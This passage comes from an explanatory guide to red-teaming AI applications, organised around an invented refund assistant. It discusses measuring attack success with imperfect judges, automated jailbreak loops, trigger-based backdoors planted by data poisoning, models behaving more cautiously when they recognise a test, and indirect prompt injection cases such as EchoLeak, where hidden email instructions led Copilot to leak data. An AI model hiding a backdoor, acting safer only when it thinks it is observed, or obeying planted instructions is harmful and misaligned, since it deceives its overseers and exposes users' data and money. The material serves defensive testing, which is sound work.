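α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Here that is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), which gives the true 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. In practice nobody knows the two error rates in advance, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a calibration set, a sample of replies that people have labelled, and giving a confidence interval with the result.

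When the true rate is low, a small error in the FPR changes the corrected rate a lot. If the FPR were 4%, the observed 6.7% would correspond to a true rate of 3.1%. At 6% it would be 0.8%, and at 7% the formula returns a negative number. A calibration set with 100 failed attempts, five of them wrongly flagged, is compatible with an FPR from about 2% to 11%. A small team would probably do better to have a person read all 67 flagged replies. That removes the false successes but doesn't recover the two real ones the judge missed, so someone should also read a sample of the replies it did not flag.

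*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) identifies two more problems with the correction. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so its estimates become very unreliable when the judge barely separates successes from failures. A judge's error rates can also differ between models, so rates measured on one model's replies may not be valid for another's. In Fiedler's test on biology exam questions, TPR − FPR for the same judge was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Correcting both with one set of error rates could lead a team to conclude with high confidence that the less accurate model was the better one. The test used exam answers rather than attacks, but the same algebra applies to both.

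Judges treat models differently in red teaming. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which attacks succeed exactly half the time against each of two systems, and a judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. The judge makes more false alarms than misses on one system and more misses than false alarms on the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. The paper also cites a real case from Andriushchenko and colleagues. With a rule-based judge, their attack succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, which reverses the order.

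The more attempts a team makes, the more likely it is to record at least one false positive. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, 50 attempts against a model that never gives a harmful reply will produce at least one "success" 92% of the time. A team that reported this figure as the attack success rate would be measuring the judge's errors rather than the model's weakness.

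### How good automated judges are

Published estimates of judges' accuracy vary widely. *Intent Laundering* (2026) compared its judge with the majority view of three human experts on 100 replies. The judge agreed with the majority on 90% of them (95% confidence interval 83% to 95%), while the experts agreed with one another 82% of the time. However, most of the replies fell into one class, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would also have scored well.

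*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion by comparing 6,642 human labels with the verdicts of four automated judges, across five attacks on four open models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, many judges were close to guessing. One correctly classified 45% of replies from a Llama model and 58% from a Gemma model when the attack was simply a direct request.

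The difference has a lot to do with which replies people labelled. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers saw only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This saved them from reading thousands of plain refusals, but it also removed the easy cases, so the accuracy figures are too pessimistic for an ordinary mix of replies. They are more relevant to the question of what a flagged success is worth. By the study's counts, people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.)

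Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per prompt, gained the most from false positives. In one comparison, it had the highest measured success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false positives. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal before concluding that the attack worked. Using several judges had limited benefit. On some goals, nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict, presumably because they share the same blind spots.

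*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on protecting models that take spoken input, gives the full error breakdown for a judge that seems good. The judge agreed with people on 91% of 500 replies. It missed three of 186 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, giving a TPR of about 98% and an FPR of about 14%. The paper argues that its measured rates are therefore upper bounds on the true ones. This holds for most rates, but not for very high ones, where the few misses outweigh the false alarms. The bound can also be very loose. With these error rates, if attacks truly succeeded 2% of the time, the measured success rate would be about 15%.

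Newer studies haven't settled on a judge that others can adopt. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-message jailbreaks, found that a GPT judge raised few false alarms but often disagreed with people, while Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. Agreement also depended on which model had written the replies. In October, *ShallowDefend* (2026) reported only moderate correlation between the judges it compared, and warned against treating any single judge's attack success rate as the truth.

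The shop can avoid much of this by choosing outcomes that ordinary software can check, such as entries in a payment log, which don't depend on how the reply sounds. For harms that need interpretation, the shop can have two people label a few hundred conversations and check how often they agree before deciding whether an automated judge is good enough.

### Uncertainty and related prompts

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate measured over a limited number of trials is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. If the shop's testers reach 7 of 100 independent goals, the Wilson method, a standard choice for proportions, gives an interval of about 3% to 14%. Suppose the programmers then change the system prompt and the testers reach 3 of 100 new goals, which gives about 1% to 8%. The measured rate has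 fallen by more than half, but a difference of four goals in 100 could easily be luck.

These intervals are valid only if the trials are independent, and prompts written by the same person on the same afternoon often aren't. Suppose the 100 goals are ten cover stories in ten wordings each. If a story about a broken kettle works on the assistant in one wording, it will probably work in most of the others. In the extreme case, where all ten wordings of a story succeed or fail together, the team has effectively run ten trials, not a hundred, and the interval should be about three times as wide.

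One remedy is to resample whole stories. Software draws ten stories at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and computes the rate across all their wordings. It does this thousands of times, and the spread of the results reflects the variation between stories. This applies Fiedler's advice to resample at the unit that matches the design of the test. Repeated attempts need the same care, since twenty attempts at each of fifty goals still cover only fifty goals.

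### What a clean result rules out

If testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. When each attempt has probability p of succeeding, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the largest success rate still reasonably compatible with the result, which is close to 3/n unless n is small. This bound is about 3% after 100 failed attempts and about 1% after 300.

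A weakness that works on 1% of attempts is a bigger risk than it seems. A customer who tries twenty times has an 18% chance of getting a refund, and among thirty such customers, at least one will almost certainly succeed. The 3/n bound assumes that the judge detects every success. If it detects only 90% of them, the bound rises to about 3.3/n.

Neither the bound nor a confidence interval covers attacks that nobody tried. Both describe what would happen if the team kept drawing attempts from the same source, and a fraudster doesn't choose from the testers' list. Even if three hundred receipts in English fail, a receipt in Portuguese could still work every time. OWASP's Guide similarly says of automated tools that a model that passes one set of tests may still fail others.

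This affects how a team should divide its attempts. With 300 of them, the shop's testers could repeat one doctored receipt 300 times and, if every attempt failed, bound its success rate at 1%. Or they could try thirty different receipts ten times each. If all ten attempts with a receipt failed, its success rate could still be as high as about 26%. But if one of the thirty works 30% of the time, ten attempts have a 97% chance of exposing it. Variety is usually more useful early in a test, and repetition becomes more useful later, when the team wants to know whether a fix has worked.

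### When one success is enough

Much red teaming doesn't need an attack success rate, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* exempts work that serves as an "existence proof" from its argument. If one customer can read another's address, the shop should fix the access check without waiting to estimate how often the attack succeeds.

Reproducing the result with the same versions and settings helps rule out a mistake in the test, but failing to reproduce it is weak evidence that the original was a fluke. If a weakness appears in 1% of attempts, there is about a 90% chance that it will not appear in ten reruns. If the test payment service recorded a refund on a late order, the refund happened, and the log is better evidence of that than ten more conversations would be.

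One success is also enough when it exposes a cause that doesn't depend on chance. If a tester finds that the refund tool accepts whatever purchase date the model supplies, the programmers can confirm it by reading the code. The repair is the same whether the model passes on a false date in 2% of attempts or in 20%.

The case of the customer with the blurred photograph is different because the assistant will misread some pictures however carefully the shop builds it. A single wrong refusal therefore doesn't settle whether the assistant is fit to launch. The shop has to know whether the assistant turns away two or twenty of every hundred honest customers, and it has to measure that rate again after every change that makes fraud harder.

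## Evaluating the model on its own

Testing a model on its own means sending inputs straight to it, without the application's help pages, tools or filters. This is usually the cheapest part of red teaming, and it can expose a fault before anyone builds a product on the model. For example, how often the refund assistant misreads a photograph of a broken kettle depends mostly on the model, so the shop can measure this before building the assistant.

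### From a fixed version to a repeatable failure

The team starts by recording the exact version of the model, because a developer can change a hosted model without changing its name. It also records any system prompt, the randomness setting, the maximum reply length and any filter that the hosting company runs in front of the model. If testers can't switch the filter off, their results describe the model and the filter together. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to match the versions and settings used in production. A test of the model without its application can't match them fully, but the shop can at least use the same randomness setting.

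The threat model determines which harms to test for, and the model's abilities narrow down the attacks worth trying. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. Larger models can often read it but smaller ones may not, so attacking a small model with base64-encoded instructions would probably waste the team's time. In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones also generally followed instructions better, which makes a model more useful but may make it easier to jailbreak. A shop that moves to a bigger model shouldn't assume that its old results still hold.

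A team can start with a published collection of prompts and add its own. OWASP AI Exchange suggests removing any attack whose success the owner would accept, but keeping it on file in case the product or its audience changes. For example, the shop may not mind if a customer gets the model to write a rude poem, but it might if it started selling to schools.

Testers also have to choose which languages to test in. Microsoft's team tested Phi-3.5 in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The developers had done the post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to refuse, only in English, yet refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. The team left open whether this holds for languages with much less written material, so an organisation whose customers speak one should test the model in that language.

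It makes sense for people to make the first attempts by hand, because they notice things that aren't on any test list. Software can then repeat and vary the promising attempts, for example by swapping in synonyms or changing the formatting. If an attack works only after a long search through variations, the effort mostly deters casual attackers. OWASP AI Exchange considers this little protection when the harm is severe, since tools for making variations are easy to get.

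For every failure, the team saves the whole input, including files and earlier messages, along with the model version, settings, reply, verdict and number of attempts. A screenshot of the reply isn't enough, because the developer who has to fix the problem can't rerun it, and in six months nobody will remember which version produced the reply.

### Reviewers who know the subject

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model works well as a judge for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech. It is less reliable for medicine, cybersecurity, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In several operations, the team brought in specialists because neither its own members nor a model could assess the replies.

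In a technical field, a wrong answer can look just like a right one. A judge may record a serious failure when the model has confidently described a chemical process that wouldn't work, or overlook two dull sentences that supply the step an amateur was missing. Only someone who knows the chemistry can tell the harmless answer from the dangerous one. The problem is milder for the refund assistant, but if the model tells a customer that she has no right to her money back, only someone who knows consumer law can say whether that is rude, mistaken or unlawful.

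Testing for emotional harm also requires experts. Microsoft's team has been writing guidelines for conversations with people in distress, with help from specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines describe the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and list possible harms to the user by severity. The work can also harm testers, who may spend days reading disturbing material, so the team argues that testers need mental health support and ways to step back from the material.

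### Five questions and the access they need

The model checklist in OWASP's Guide has nearly seventy entries under eight headings. Some entries overlap, and a few, such as "Evaluating unknown vulnerabilities", can't be carried out as written. The list also includes recovering the system prompt, which is a test of the application because a bare model doesn't have a system prompt. Most of the other entries can be reduced to five questions.

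| Question | Typical test | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model produce harmful output? | Plain requests, jailbreaks and long conversations | Permission to send it inputs |
| Does it treat groups of people differently? | Many outputs from prompts that omit or vary a person's sex, age or origin | The same, plus people to label the outputs |
| Does it leak training data? | Attempts to make it repeat private or copyrighted text | The same, plus a way to search the training data |
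| Could it help someone do something dangerous? | Difficult tasks in fields such as hacking or chemistry | A version that doesn't refuse, and experts |
| Did anyone tamper with it before delivery? | Checks on where the model and its data came from, and searches for hidden triggers | The supplier's records, ideally with the training data and parameters |

When a model produces a name with a telephone number, testers can't tell from the reply alone whether it has repeated a real record or invented a plausible one, so searching the training data matters. Refusals make dangerous capabilities hard to assess too. If a model refuses to explain an attack on a power station, testers can't tell how much it could explain, if anything, until someone gets past the refusal.

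The shop rents its model, so it can answer the first two questions itself and only part of the third. For the other questions, it has to ask the developer which tests were run and on which version of the model.

### Bias in pictures and instructions inside pictures

Microsoft's fifty-picture test for gender bias depended on careful wording. One prompt asked for a standing secretary talking to a seated boss in a conference room. It didn't specify either person's sex, so the model had to supply both. Bullwinkel and colleagues printed four of the pictures but no counts, so the case is more useful as an example of test design than as a measurement of the model's bias.

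Fifty pictures can reveal a strong bias but not measure it precisely. If 5 of the 50 bosses were women (an invented result), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 21%. That rules out an even split but can't distinguish a true share of 10% from one of 20%. The team also has to decide what a fair result would be, such as half or the share of women among real managers, because a larger sample won't determine that.

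An ordinary user can get such a stereotype without attacking the model. The Microsoft team thinks harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who wasn't looking for it than when an attacker works to extract it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

In the team's other case with pictures, the model often obeyed illegal requests overlaid on an image but usually refused them as text. The team put this down to insufficient safety training. Testers who had tried only text would have thought much better of the model. Testers can guard against this by sending the same set of goals through every type of input and reporting the rates separately, because an average would partly hide the weak one. This matters to the shop because its customers upload photographs all day.

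### How an automated attack works

Automated red teaming commonly replaces the human tester with a loop of models. An attacker model receives a goal and writes a prompt, and the target, the model under test, replies. A judge then scores how fully the reply meets the goal, often between 0 and 1. The attacker uses the reply and score to write a new prompt, and the loop continues until the score passes a threshold or the attempt budget runs out.

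Red teamers can search for a successful attack in several ways. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, an attacker model refines its prompt based on each of the target's replies. Tree of Attacks with Pruning explores several lines of attack at once and drops the weak ones. Crescendo spreads the attack over a conversation that starts harmlessly and escalates. None of these methods requires access to the target's parameters, so outsiders can use them on a model they can reach only through an API.

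PyRIT, Microsoft's free toolkit, supplies the parts for such loops. It has sets of prompts, converters that translate or encode them, ready-made attack strategies, and scorers for replies in text and other media. A normal model may refuse to write attacks, so PyRIT can instead use versions of powerful models that lack the usual restrictions. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the toolkit moved their work from fully manual probing to a process with automated support. They still want people to choose the risks, design attacks on whole systems and define new kinds of harm.

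The loop rewards the attacker model for getting a high score from the judge, which isn't quite the same as causing harm. If the judge tends to mistake long, confident replies for harmful ones, the loop will gradually find prompts that produce long, confident replies. A judge's errors therefore distort the results more than they would with a fixed list of prompts, because the search favours prompts that trigger them. OWASP recommends reviewing the output of automated tools by hand for false positives and false negatives. It also warns that a model can fail a set of tests without being insecure, since the tests may suit a different type of model.

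### The claim of "weeks to hours"

PyRIT's users still have to know which attack to pick and how to connect the parts. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that handles both. The operator types a goal in plain English, and the agent selects from more than 45 attacks and 450 prompt transformations, writes the code, runs it and compiles a report. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers say this reduces weeks of work to hours.

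All three work at Dreadnode, the company that offers the platform. Dheekonda also helped write Microsoft's paper on red teaming 100 products and the paper that introduced PyRIT, so he knows the older approach well, but he isn't a neutral judge of the new one.

Dheekonda and colleagues' evidence is one test of Llama Scout, a Meta model, that took about three hours. The agent pursued 68 goals with three types of attack, making 674 attacks and 7,727 attempts in total, and the operator wrote no code. The researchers conclude that this "directly validates" their claim, but the test didn't include a team doing the same job by hand to compare the three hours with. Citing their own unpublished operations, they acknowledge that a fuller assessment would take days. They also acknowledge that they haven't compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's.

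The three hours also can't include much checking. The run produced 573 findings, and one person spending two minutes reading each would need about 19 hours.

The paper's headline success rate of 85% very likely includes 152 attacks that its own results table counts as refusals. The table classes 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) as jailbreaks, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. The 85% matches the 573 findings divided by the 674 attacks, but jailbreaks and partial successes add up to only 421. The difference is 152, which is also the number of findings with the lowest severity in the table. The rates for the three types of attack are 100%, 100% and 96%, which can't average 85%, so they are presumably based on something else, perhaps goals.

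Kimi K2 wrote the attacks and also judged the replies. Its verdicts may still be right, but any misunderstanding of a goal is likely to affect both the prompt and the score. Dheekonda and colleagues accept that such judges make mistakes, such as scoring a partly compliant reply as a full jailbreak, and their platform lets people correct the verdicts.

An agent plausibly saves a specialist a lot of programming, and it might give a small company without a specialist a first set of attacks that the company couldn't otherwise have run. It saves time in setting up and running attacks, but deciding what to test and checking whether the results are true still take about as long as before.

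### A trigger that behavioural tests miss

All these methods can find a failure only if a person or program sends an input that causes it. An attacker who can influence a model's training may be able to make that input almost impossible to guess. Data poisoning means planting documents in the training data to change what the model learns. It can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase.

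Researchers had generally assumed that to poison a model, an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of its training data, such as 0.1%, which would be a huge amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to meaningless text.

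The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to plant about 600 times as much.

The researchers measured success by having the models continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the outputs, which measures how improbable the words are. An increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, while the models wrote normally without it.

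Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that would worry a red team more than gibberish. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, even those containing a similar phrase, and it did about as well as an unpoisoned model on standard benchmarks.

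A red team testing that model would find very little wrong with it. If the trigger were six random letters, there would be about 309 million possibilities, and a million random guesses would have roughly a 0.3% chance of including the right one. An automated loop wouldn't help much either, because it depends on learning from near misses, and a near miss gets the same refusal as any other prompt. The 3/n bound also doesn't cover a trigger that nobody sent.

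OWASP AI Exchange lists checking a model's normal performance as a way to detect poisoning. This can catch an attack that changes the model's everyday behaviour, such as one that makes it rate a certain brand too highly, but it would miss a backdoor that leaves that behaviour unchanged.

The study doesn't show that this attack would work on a finished commercial model. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings on the question as inconclusive. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. It also notes that getting documents into the training data is harder for attackers than producing enough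 of them, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

The shop's customers aren't going to poison a language model, so this threat ranks low for the shop. Organisations with more determined enemies will find most of the useful evidence outside the model's replies. They can ask the supplier where the training data came from, who could edit it, how the supplier filtered it, and whether anyone has searched the finished model for backdoors.

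### When a model recognises a test

Even without a planted trigger, a model may also behave differently in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. A model can recognize a test prompt from an implausible story, an order number such as TEST-001, or an overly convenient opportunity to misbehave. If it then behaves more carefully, the test will make it look safer than it is.

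Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 5% of a certain kind of request when it treats them as real, and to none when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of the test prompts, the team will measure a rate of 3%. If it recognises 90%, they will measure 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. Sending more prompts of the same kind doesn't help, because they contain the same clues that they are tests.

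The bias could also go the other way, if a model is less cautious when it treats a test as a harmless exercise. In the Llama Scout run, one of the two most reliable request framings involved an invented safety researcher. That doesn't prove that the model treated the request as a test, but it is a reason not to assume that signs of a test always make a model more cautious.

Testers can use matched pairs of prompts to check whether a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. A shop, for example, could take a real complaint, remove the personal details, and write a second version with a placeholder name and an obviously artificial order number. If the model handles the two versions differently over many repetitions, the artificial details are affecting the result. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can search it for remarks about being tested.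 Such remarks are informative, but their absence is only weak evidence that the model is unaffected, because it may respond to a clue without mentioning it. The best remedy is probably to make the tests resemble real use as closely as possible, which is easier for a shop with years of customers' messages than for a developer who has to imagine how people will use a new model.

### From the model to the product

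Even a realistic test of a model on its own may not predict what happens in a product. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attack that works on a model may fail against the system around it. A filter may stop the attack before it reaches the model. But a system prompt that tells the model to be generous to unhappy customers could make it easier to fool.

Sometimes the application determines whether a reply does any harm. OWASP's Guide mentions a weakness involving images in Markdown, a simple format for text. A manipulated model can put private data in the link to an image. If the chat window loads the image automatically, the data goes to the attacker's server, but the same reply is harmless if the application checks the address first.

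OWASP recommends using the model's results to decide what to try on the system, and checking whether each weakness reappears there. Suppose 9 of the shop's 40 doctored receipts get the bare model to accept a late return (again, invented numbers). The testers then upload those nine through the customer's page. The software that converts the PDFs may drop the faint text before it reaches the model. The testers should also upload some of the 31 that failed, because the shop's own instructions might make one of them work.

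## Testing the application built around the model

Uploading the nine successful receipts through the customer's page tests only one route into the model. The refund assistant has several more, and some are easy to forget because they don't pass through the chat window. Testers therefore first map every route by which text enters the model and every place where its output has an effect.

### A map of inputs and effects

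The input side of the shop's map, invented like the rest of the example, has six entries.

| Text that enters the model | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's developers |
| Customer's message | Anyone with an account |
| Receipt or photograph | The customer, or whoever gave the customer the file |
| Help pages | Shop staff, and any outsider who can comment on a page |
| Order record | The shop's software, except for the delivery note, which the customer typed at the checkout |
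| Parcel-tracking result | The courier company |

The assistant's output appears in the chat window, where it may contain links and images. It also supplies the search terms for looking up orders, the details of a refund, and the summary that staff read before approving a large refund.

The testers then mark the trust boundaries, the points where data from a less trusted source reaches a part of the application with more authority. The delivery note crosses one of these boundaries. A customer can type anything into it when buying the kettle. Weeks later, the note reaches the model inside an order record that otherwise contains only the shop's own data, and the model may then issue a refund.

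To check such a map for the risk of data theft, testers can look for the combination that Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. The refund assistant has the first two, and it has the third if its chat window loads images from any address. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but it doesn't prevent a wrong refund, which requires only an attacker's text and a tool that issues refunds.

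Many injections do no damage, such as a planted sentence that makes the assistant answer in rhyme. Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user didn't intend. Most of the testers' time is best spent on routes that connect an untrusted source to a harmful effect.

### Why indirect prompt injection persists

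Indirect prompt injection persists because the user's request and the outside document reach the model as one stream of text, and the model is trained to follow instructions in its input. Microsoft notes that a plain text file is enough to carry out the attack.

Developers can label the untrusted part of the input. Microsoft's technique for this, Spotlighting, has three versions: putting random markers around the document, inserting a special character between its words, or encoding the whole document so that it looks nothing like the user's request. The system prompt then tells the model not to obey anything in the labelled text. This makes injection less likely to work, but that instruction is also text in the same stream, and the model may not follow it.

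Labels also can't change the fact that, as Microsoft points out, any text is included because it might influence the output. The shop wants the receipt to affect whether the customer gets a refund. The model should use the purchase date on the receipt but ignore a line saying "already approved", even though both are text in a document the customer supplied.

Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore assume that a model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output, and that any private information in the input will also appear in the output. This assumption is useful for design and testing because testers can examine what the worst output would do without first finding the words that produce it. It is far too pessimistic as a prediction, since most planted documents fail.

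If the model may produce any output, code outside the model has to decide whether an action is allowed, using data that the attacker can't write. For the refund tool, that code should take the customer's identity from the login and the purchase date from the order database. Other customers' records should stay out of the model's input, since the model may not follow an instruction to keep them secret.

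Microsoft calls a defence deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail, and probabilistic if it only makes the attack less likely to succeed. It prefers deterministic defences but concedes that reliably detecting injections is an open research problem. In separate guidance for developers, Microsoft recommends assuming that indirect injection is inevitable and designing systems to contain it.

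### The system prompt and retrieval

Testers read the system prompt for rules and secrets. For each rule, they check whether any code enforces it, then try to break the rule through the ordinary customer page. The shop fails this test if its $100 refund limit appears only in the prompt, and the fix is to enforce the limit in the refund tool. The prompt can still state the limit, because that helps the assistant explain it to customers.

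Testers also try to get the assistant to reveal its system prompt. A leak matters mainly when the prompt contains a secret, such as a password, and the fix is to take the secret out of the prompt. OWASP AI Exchange advises confirming that controls work in normal use before attacking them. Otherwise, testers can't distinguish a control that fails under attack from one that never worked.

OWASP AI Exchange separates tests of retrieval from tests of the chat. Testers put a harmless marker phrase in a document, load it through the process that handles genuine help pages, and check that realistic questions retrieve it. Once this works, they test whether the model acts on an instruction planted in the same place. Pasting the document straight into the prompt would skip the steps that might drop it or cut it in half. Testers should also plant the text in documents that rank low in the search, because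 software that reorders the results may move them up.

Whose access the testers use matters, because an outsider who can only comment on a help page is a different threat from an employee who can rewrite it. OWASP AI Exchange also suggests forging a document's author or date to see whether the system then gives the document more weight. The fix for a forged author is to have the indexing software record who uploaded the file instead of reading the author's name from the file.

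It is easy to overlook whether deleted documents still affect the assistant's answers. To test this, testers can remove last year's returns policy and ask the assistant about returns. If the search index or a cache still holds the old page, the assistant may answer from it, and a customer may lose a refund even without an attack.

### Tools and their permissions

The most useful test of the refund tool bypasses the model. Testers send prepared requests directly to the tool, including requests to refund a late order, another customer's order and an order that the shop has already refunded. Any payment that the shop's rules forbid is a failure, and the fix belongs in the tool's server code. These tests are quick, and repeating one usually gives the same result because no step is random.

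The testers then put the model back and count how often planted text leads it to request a forbidden refund. They also list what each tool can do that its job doesn't require. If the order search accepts any name, a stranger can use it to look for someone's address. Microsoft notes that injection attacks depend on the application having the same access as its user, so narrower permissions limit the damage. The risk could be greater for the refund assistant, because its tool may be able to pay any customer, while the user is entitled to one refund at most.

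Some tools can also send data out. For example, an application that can write to a public website can publish private data there. Microsoft also describes a way to leak data without sending a message, in which an attacker learns one yes-or-no fact by observing whether the application called a tool.

Where code can't judge an action, the application can ask a person. Copilot in Outlook, for example, drafts an email, but the user has to approve and send it. At this layer, testers check that planted text can't bypass the approval step. Tests of the system in operation cover whether people read what they approve.

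### Input and output filters

An input filter checks text for attacks before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's reply for forbidden content. Testers first confirm that the filter receives the text it is supposed to check. If an input filter scans chat messages but not the text of uploaded receipts, it will miss an attack in a doctored receipt, however well it scores on chat messages. Developers can fix this by sending text from every untrusted source through the input filter.

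Testers measure how many attacks a filter misses and how many ordinary messages it blocks. For output filters, OWASP suggests that handwritten test cases may be more efficient than trying to get a model to produce forbidden text. The cases should cover every language customers use.

A filter can also run before an assistant reads a message. Microsoft (2026) announced one in July that scans email for injections and quarantines messages it flags with high confidence. This protects every assistant that reads the mailbox, but the filter has to classify an email before anyone knows what the employee will ask the assistant to do with it.

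### Links, images and other customers' data

Testers can check whether the chat window leaks data without having to manipulate the model. They feed the window prepared replies containing links and images that point to their own server, then see whether the browser contacts that server. Both can carry data out, but a link does so only if somebody clicks it. The application can refuse to display links and images, or allow only those that point to a short list of approved addresses.

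Neither route is new. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024. A phishing email led the assistant to search the user's inbox and hide what it found, as invisible characters, in a link for the user to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. The paper also reports that Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its Q for Business assistant by not displaying links.

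To test whether one customer can see another's data, the testers create two accounts and put a distinctive phrase in each one's orders. Logged in as one customer, they ask for the other's order, first directly and then through a planted document. They check both what the search returned and what the assistant wrote. OWASP AI Exchange counts a search that returns a record the user isn't allowed to see as a failure, even if the model never repeats it. Caches need the same test, because a stored answer about one customer's parcel might go to the next person who asks. The fix is to have the search and the cache use the customer number from the login.

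### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email and files, involved nearly all of these parts. Researchers at Aim Labs found it in January 2025, reported it privately to Microsoft and named it EchoLeak. In the attack, an outsider sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, retrieval adds the email to the model's input, and the reply sends confidential data to the outsider's server without the employee clicking on anything.

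Reddy and Gujral (2025) retrace the attack in *EchoLeak*, working from Aim Labs' account. The remedies in this table are broadly the ones they propose, not a record of what Microsoft changed.

| Component | What went wrong | Remedy at that component |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Missed instructions that read like an ordinary business request | Update it, and don't rely on it alone |
| Retrieval | Put an outsider's email in the same input as internal files | Separate the two, or leave outside email out |
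| Output filter | Removed some forms of link but not others | Remove every form of outside link and image |
| Chat window | Loaded an image automatically | Load no images from untrusted addresses |
| List of allowed addresses | Included a Microsoft service that could pass a request on to an outside server | Remove such services or restrict what they fetch |

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on June 11. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft reported no known attacks on them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. According to both records, an attacker needed no special access or help from the user.

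The list of allowed addresses was a deterministic defence and worked as written, but whoever wrote it had apparently not considered what one of the permitted services could fetch. Testers should therefore test what the service at each permitted address can reach.

EchoLeak was unusual mainly because it needed no click. Reddy and Gujral say that people largely considered prompt injection theoretical before EchoLeak, but that seems overstated, given the 2024 Copilot flaw and Willison's remark that he had already seen such attacks in a dozen products.

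A related attack called ShadowLeak targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the research agent sent the data out from the provider's side, so the request might not appear in the records of the user's browser or company. Even a perfectly secure chat window wouldn't have stopped it. The provider fixed the problem in early August 2025. A map of effects needs to list the agent's own web browsing separately from the display.

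### Competitions and benchmarks for injected agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. On average, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, direct attacks 5.7%, and the two together 12.7%. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives only about 3.4%, so the averages evidently weight the attempts in some other way and can't be compared with per-attempt rates from other studies.

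*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that dealt only with indirect injection. In 41 scenarios, 464 participants controlled one piece of outside data, such as an email or a code comment. An attack normally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. Out of 271,588 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

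Even Opus 4.5, which had the best result, failed at least once on 13 of the 37 goals in the main rounds. Requiring attacks to stay hidden also lowers the success rates, though a shop loses the money from a refund whether or not the assistant mentions it. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also met the conditions for the final reply.

In other respects the competition made attacks easier. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, which few real attackers would. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks on a single turn. The co-authors include staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models did well, though the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

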